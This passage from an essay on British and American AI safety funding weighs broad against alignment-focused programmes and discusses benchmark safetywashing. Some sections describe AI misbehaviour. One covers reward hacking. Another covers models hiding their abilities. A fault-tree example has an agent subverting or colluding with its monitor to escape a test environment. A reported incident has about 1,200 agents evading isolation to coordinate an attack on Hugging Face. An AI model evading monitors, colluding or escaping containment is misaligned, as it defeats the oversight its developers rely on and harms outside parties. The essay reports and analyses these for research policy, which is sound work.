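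The distance measure is more convincing. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a real but moderate gap.

Their data come from conferences, where computer scientists publish. An economist who works on AI control and publishes in an economics journal wouldn't appear in the data, and neither would most lawyers and sociologists. Co-authorship data also don't show what people read. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of the safety literature, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), cites work on aviation, patient safety and system safety as well as machine learning, so ideas can cross between fields even when their members don't write together.

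Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, departments and funding streams for the divide, and recommend joint venues with mixed review panels. They collected no funding data, so their study can't show whether a joint grant call would narrow the gap. Someone could test this by comparing winning applicants' co-authors before and after the award with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

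### What goes with joint work, and would it carry over?

Independence from the host matters in nearly all the accounts. Viseu was on the facility's payroll, Rabinow and Bennett were funded by the research centre, and the ELSI working group answered to the agency whose science it examined. Each lost the argument when they disagreed with the host. Distance can be a problem too, since ELSI's critics also complained that it was too far from the science. An outside funder can bring disciplines together without making one depend on another by paying each directly and having them work on one problem. The British AI programmes mostly paid the disciplines directly, since university researchers held the grants and lawyers or social scientists led some of the projects.

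The number of social scientists on a project and when they join also seem to matter. One social scientist among 30 technical staff had nobody to back her up in a meeting. She had joined after others decided what the facility was for, and her colleagues expected her to give them a list of issues they could tick off. Social scientists can influence the research question more easily if they help write the proposal than if they join after the award.

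Someone also needs to have the job of using the results. Dolan and colleagues advise funders to decide who will turn research into policy, and either train and support researchers to do it or give the job to someone else. The ELSI task force on insurance had that job, and its recommendations reached the White House within a few years. Dolan and colleagues also think it would be a mistake to require every project to show a direct effect on policy.

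These lessons come from small numbers of cases, and AI differs from those cases in ways that could weaken or strengthen the lessons. Governments paid for the American part of the genome project, so Congress could reserve 5% of NIH's share for ELSI. Companies pay for most advanced AI development, and a public funder can't reserve a share of their budgets. It can only fund outside researchers and hope the companies give them access. AI also changes faster than genetics did. The first ELSI grants came eighteen years before the law against genetic discrimination, while AISI's systemic grants were meant to address risks two to five years away.

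Alignment research also differs from genome research in that people's judgements are used to train AI models. A psychologist who finds out why raters prefer flattery is studying part of how the model is made, whereas ethicists' work could not have changed the sequence of the human genome. The complaint that ELSI ran separately from the science therefore applies better to research on how hospitals or courts use AI than to the experiments on human judges.

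## Did the breadth help alignment or dilute it?

Critics who say that breadth diluted alignment research could mean that wider programmes took money alignment would otherwise have received, used up the time of a small number of experts, or stretched the word "safety" until it no longer helped funders choose what to support. Each claim needs its own evidence, since money could be plentiful while experts were scarce.

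Roytburg and Miller describe the opposite complaint, a "distraction argument" which holds that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes funding, talent and attention away from harms that already affect marginalised people. Someone who studies biased diagnostic tools could therefore make much the same complaint about the Alignment Project that an alignment researcher makes about Responsible AI UK.

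### Would the money have gone to alignment?

The table lists the main British programmes by date. It includes Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Safeguarded AI relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives the programme's budget.

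| Programme | Began | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK | May 2023 | £31m, later £35m | UKRI |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59m | ARIA |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4m of a planned £8.5m | AISI |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | AISI |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15m, later over £27m | AISI with other governments, companies and charities |

Responsible AI UK is the largest of the broad programmes, but it almost certainly took no money from alignment research. UKRI started it six months before AISI existed, using money meant to speed up the adoption of AI and other technologies. That money would otherwise probably have gone to UKRI's other aims for AI, such as productivity and healthcare. UKRI later backed the Alignment Project, so funding responsible AI did not stop it from funding alignment.

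The systemic grants are a closer case because AISI paid for them. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, so the £4 million first phase was about 6% of a year's spending at that rate. But AISI had no alignment grants in 2024. Its answers to applicants described the systemic competition as an extension of its work on testing models, so the money would otherwise most likely have gone to more testing.

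If AISI had saved the £4 million for alignment, it could have funded roughly nine more projects at the Alignment Project's average award of about £450,000. Another 41 shortlisted teams received no award, though AISI hasn't said whether it turned them down for lack of money or lack of merit. The loss to alignment would be smaller than nine projects, because several of the systemic grants went to work on how AI agents behave.

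The Challenge Fund is the only case where societal resilience research competes directly with alignment research for money, since Research Connect lists both in the same call, along with safeguards and control. At £200,000 each, the fund's £5 million pays for 25 projects, so every award for societal resilience leaves one fewer for the other three areas. The AI Security Institute's grants page doesn't show how the fund was split among the four.

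Alignment funding came after the broad programmes and grew larger than the systemic grants, which counts against the claim that breadth took money from alignment. If AISI moved the unspent £4.5 million of the systemic fund into its later schemes, as seems likely, then money went from broad work to work closer to alignment. But this order of events doesn't show that the broad programmes led to the alignment funding. Transformer points out that the Alignment Project opened a week after the White House called for similar funding, and Peter Kyle justified the project by the growing abilities of AI systems. The broad programmes could also have delayed alignment funding, since AISI might have opened alignment grants in October 2024, nine months earlier than it did, if it had not been busy with other work.

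A delay would have mattered because so few others were funding this work. Open Philanthropy, its largest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate by Transformer, whose main funder is also Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project's opening £15 million was worth about $20 million. Even so, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge".

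### Did breadth use up scarce people?

The systemic grants took little time from alignment specialists. People outside AISI and UKRI reviewed the applications. At three hours each, 150 reviewers make 450 hours, or about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, and most of them were probably not alignment researchers.

The Alignment Project took much more of specialists' time. AISI's own researchers judged more than 800 short applications, and each of the 101 shortlisted teams worked with one of these researchers for several weeks. If each team took one day a week for four weeks, that comes to 404 days, or nearly two years of one researcher's working time. A call open only to computer scientists would have needed much of the same effort, but economists and psychologists who were new to the subject probably needed more help than computer scientists did.

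Whether helping a newcomer is a good use of a specialist's time depends on how soon the newcomer can work alone. Suppose a specialist spends four days helping an economist, who then works on the project for a year of 220 working days. Alignment research gains if the economist's year is worth more than those four days, which are just under 2% of a specialist's year. If the economist needs a day of help every week for 44 weeks, the threshold rises to 20%. An economist who brings a nearly finished theorem, as some of those working on incentives could, should easily meet either threshold. A historian who first has to learn how developers train models might not meet the higher one within a one-year grant.

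Broad grants may also have drawn researchers away from alignment. This is unlikely for a sociologist who studies council offices, since she would hardly have worked on interpretability without the grant. It is more plausible for the machine-learning groups that won systemic grants. Nobody has tracked what those groups would otherwise have done, and some might have worked on making models more capable rather than on alignment.

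The twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied published 2,874 "pure" safety papers and 2,959 "pure" ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. But 9,634 authors wrote only about safety, compared with 7,264 who wrote only about ethics. Technical safety was therefore not short of people compared with its supposed rival, although these counts are a rough check and include a lot of robustness work that has little to do with deceptive models.

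Anthropic's alignment team wrote in its 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that it wants progress on many of the listed problems but cannot invest in them itself. This shortage of capacity is the best argument for recruiting outsiders, but also a reason to be careful about how much of the specialists' time they take up.

### Did "safety" stretch too far?

The best-known warning about the meaning of safety came from technical researchers writing about their own field. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit known for its concern with catastrophic risk. They asked whether a model's score on a safety benchmark measures anything beyond its general ability.

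They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. That one mix accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by safety and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

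ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed ones give −100%.

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests, which measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results, scored so that a higher number always means a safer model.

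| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer, a usual measure of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
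| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

These results weaken the case for blaming social science for the confusion. The benchmarks that mostly measured general ability included those for alignment and for the oversight of advanced models, which are core technical subjects. The main bias benchmarks, on a subject critics might regard as padding, measured something that did not automatically improve as models became more capable. Machine-learning researchers had stretched the word themselves. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and that two other bias tests correlated with capability at about 76%.

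Ren and colleagues' criticism of oversight research goes too far in one respect. The debate experiments described earlier used reading questions like those in QuALITY, but compared judges who saw a debate with judges who didn't. A test that tracks capability across 26 models can still measure that difference fairly. Ren and colleagues accept the same point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts. It works for comparing two methods on one model, but mostly measures accuracy when used to compare different models.

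Later researchers have extended the criticism to AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that Ren and colleagues did not rerun the same agents under matched conditions. It also cites a check of twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, which found that the benchmarks often disagreed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, is somewhat more encouraging, finding that capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability to hidden malicious instructions much more than general improvement would predict.

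*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that no benchmark can establish by itself whether a system is safe, because safety also depends on the users and setting. For example, it says GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2, a 2019 model, because GPT-5 has enough knowledge to help someone design a weapon.

Grant calls can define safety as loosely as benchmarks do. The AI Safety Institute called the scope of its systemic grants "deliberately broad", and UKRI's definition of safety for Responsible AI UK covered nearly anything that makes a system work as intended. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that the boundary matters in practice because it influences who counts as an expert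 and whom politicians consult.

Their definition is reasonable for a field but a poor filter for a grant competition, because applicants describe their own aims. A team that wants to build an AI guide for investors only has to say that the guide will protect them from bad advice.

Ren and colleagues' approach suggests a sharper question for a panel: would the problem go away if models simply became more capable? A proposal to make a medical chatbot more accurate fails this test, since its developer will do that anyway. Proposals to study nurses who stop checking doses, or models that hide their abilities, pass because both problems could get worse as models improve. The test rejects some work in both computing and social science, and it would have removed some alignment proposals that read very well. It would also reject some useful work on faults that later models will fix but that could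 injure patients in the meantime.

### The specialists' case, and the replies to it

Nearly all the problems on Anthropic's list are technical, and the difficulties only become clear to someone who works with models. In activation monitoring, for example, researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal signals to detect behaviour such as writing insecure code. They have few real examples of dangerous behaviour, so they have to train the classifier on invented ones, and it may then miss real cases. An economist is unlikely to foresee this by thinking about incentives. Anthropic also notes that it often meets AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but struggle to find work that developers could use. A lawyer will probably find this even harder.

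The same document also supports the case for breadth. Anthropic warns that a model can learn to exploit systematic errors in the reward that trains it, as a student might learn which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher marks as correct. When the reward comes from people's ratings, cognitive scientists study these errors. Marcelo Mattar, the cognitive scientist on the AI Security Institute's list of advisers for the Alignment Project, says his discipline offers essential insights for alignment.

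Two other advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, want something stronger than experiments and support work on provable guarantees. Lincoln says a solution must withstand "optimization pressure", meaning a system that searches hard for any gap. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, also emphasises technical work, which he says can clarify how severe the risks are and reduce them. None of the three objects to funding other disciplines, and the programme they advise invites newcomers from other fields.

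Safety engineering shows why each side needs the other. The AI Security Institute maps the risks of AI systems that escape control using fault tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis, two methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work Dobbe applied to AI, developed the second method. In a fault tree, an engineer starts with an accident and works back through the failures that must combine to cause it.

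Suppose an AI agent tries to break out of its test environment in 1% of runs, and its monitor fails in 5% of runs. If the two are independent, the agent escapes in 0.05% of runs. But Anthropic warns that monitors may fail in exactly the episodes where the agent misbehaves, because the agent has subverted the monitor or is colluding with it. If every attempt coincided with a failure, the agent would escape in 1% of runs, 20 times as often. An engineer who brought the method from aviation might assume independence, since engine parts don't deliberately defeat their monitors, while an alignment researcher would recognize the mistake but might never have thought to use the method.

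Roytburg and Miller describe another objection, the "scoping argument", in which engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to implement in a model's design or training. The complaint is often fair, but some social research does give engineers something specific. The NSF project on personal data and privacy, for example, uses ethnography to help organisations decide how strong a privacy guarantee should be, expressed as a number that engineers can use directly. A funder could ask social scientists which decision their findings would change, without requiring every project to produce code.

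The people who argued for breadth in 2025 wanted different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, in *AI Safety for Everyone*, want to treat AI like other technologies with safety problems, so that people with no interest in existential risk feel able to take part. They concede that researchers still need to work out what a sociotechnical approach means for safety in practice. A specialist could accept either position and still spend most of a budget on alignment, but couldn't do the same with Dobbe's view that safety can't be built into the model alone.

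### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (METR, 2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to do well in an evaluation. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

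In October 2024, 21 months before the attack, AISI invited research on how agents behave towards one another. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* described some of the winning projects as studying how competition or collusion could emerge without anyone designing it. A funder interested only in how single models behave would have missed this subject, so the attack supports AISI's choice to include it.

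It doesn't show that the grants helped. There is no sign that OpenAI, METR or anyone else used results from those projects. The games the projects study may also differ from what happened. In the public goods game described earlier, each player gains by letting the others contribute. Copies of one agent working on the same kind of task have much less reason to cheat each other, so they may cooperate easily, and the harm falls on an outsider such as Hugging Face.

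Computer scientists lead most of the projects on agents, so the incident supports funding a wide range of subjects more than a wide range of disciplines. METR's recommendations are better evidence for including other disciplines. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. More than a year earlier, Carl Macrae had won a systemic grant to study how people investigate and learn from AI incidents.

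METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Explaining the effect of training takes a specialist in machine learning. Examining deployment conditions means asking who approved the set-up, who was supposed to read the logs and why nobody stopped the agents sooner. Accident investigators in other industries have long asked such questions.

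Neither group can do much without the company's cooperation. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and METR says the report was greatly improved by OpenAI's willingness to share more of its data. A university team with a £200,000 grant from AISI would have no right to that data.

### Were broad programmes easier to cut?

Breadth was a political risk in the United States. In July 2025, the administration that set out to close NSF's social science directorate was also calling for funding like the Alignment Project's. A proposal on deceptive models therefore had political support in Washington when one on misinformation did not. But NSF chose which grants to terminate largely by subject, and about a third of them came from outside its education and social science directorates. A narrow remit doesn't guarantee generous funding either. According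 to Mint, AISI's American equivalent, which tests models, gets just $10 million a year.

In Britain, narrow programmes closed too. UK AISI says a second round of the Alignment Project is unlikely in 2026, and the systemic grants apparently never had a second round. Alignment still did better, since the Alignment Project nearly doubled its funding before it closed. Responsible AI UK, the broadest of the programmes, was still awarding small grants in 2026, mainly because UKRI had committed five years of funding at the start.

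Ministers defended both broad and narrow programmes by arguing that they would help AI adoption. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government said the Challenge Fund would raise public trust and help to "remove barriers" to adopting AI. The government also said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". If ministers fund safety research to speed up adoption, they have little reason to care how many disciplines take part.

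By October 2026 the UK government's main argument was security. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported plans for another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory, announced days before the budget. *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, a UA.News article relaying a Channel NewsAsia report, said the same package included £23 million to study the economic impact of AI, nearly six times the first phase of the systemic grants. Economists can evidently still win large sums from a government preoccupied with cyber-attacks, but studying AI's effects on the economy is not the same as making AI safer.

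Technical programmes can also bring in other disciplines without advertising it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI is as mathematical as any programme in the table, but ARIA's *Funded projects* includes sociotechnical integration among the teams' specialisms, alongside category theory and formal verification. ARIA still listed the programme's funding as open in September 2026. Social scientists on such teams are probably safer from political cuts than those in a programme named after their field, although they may have less say over what the programme is for.
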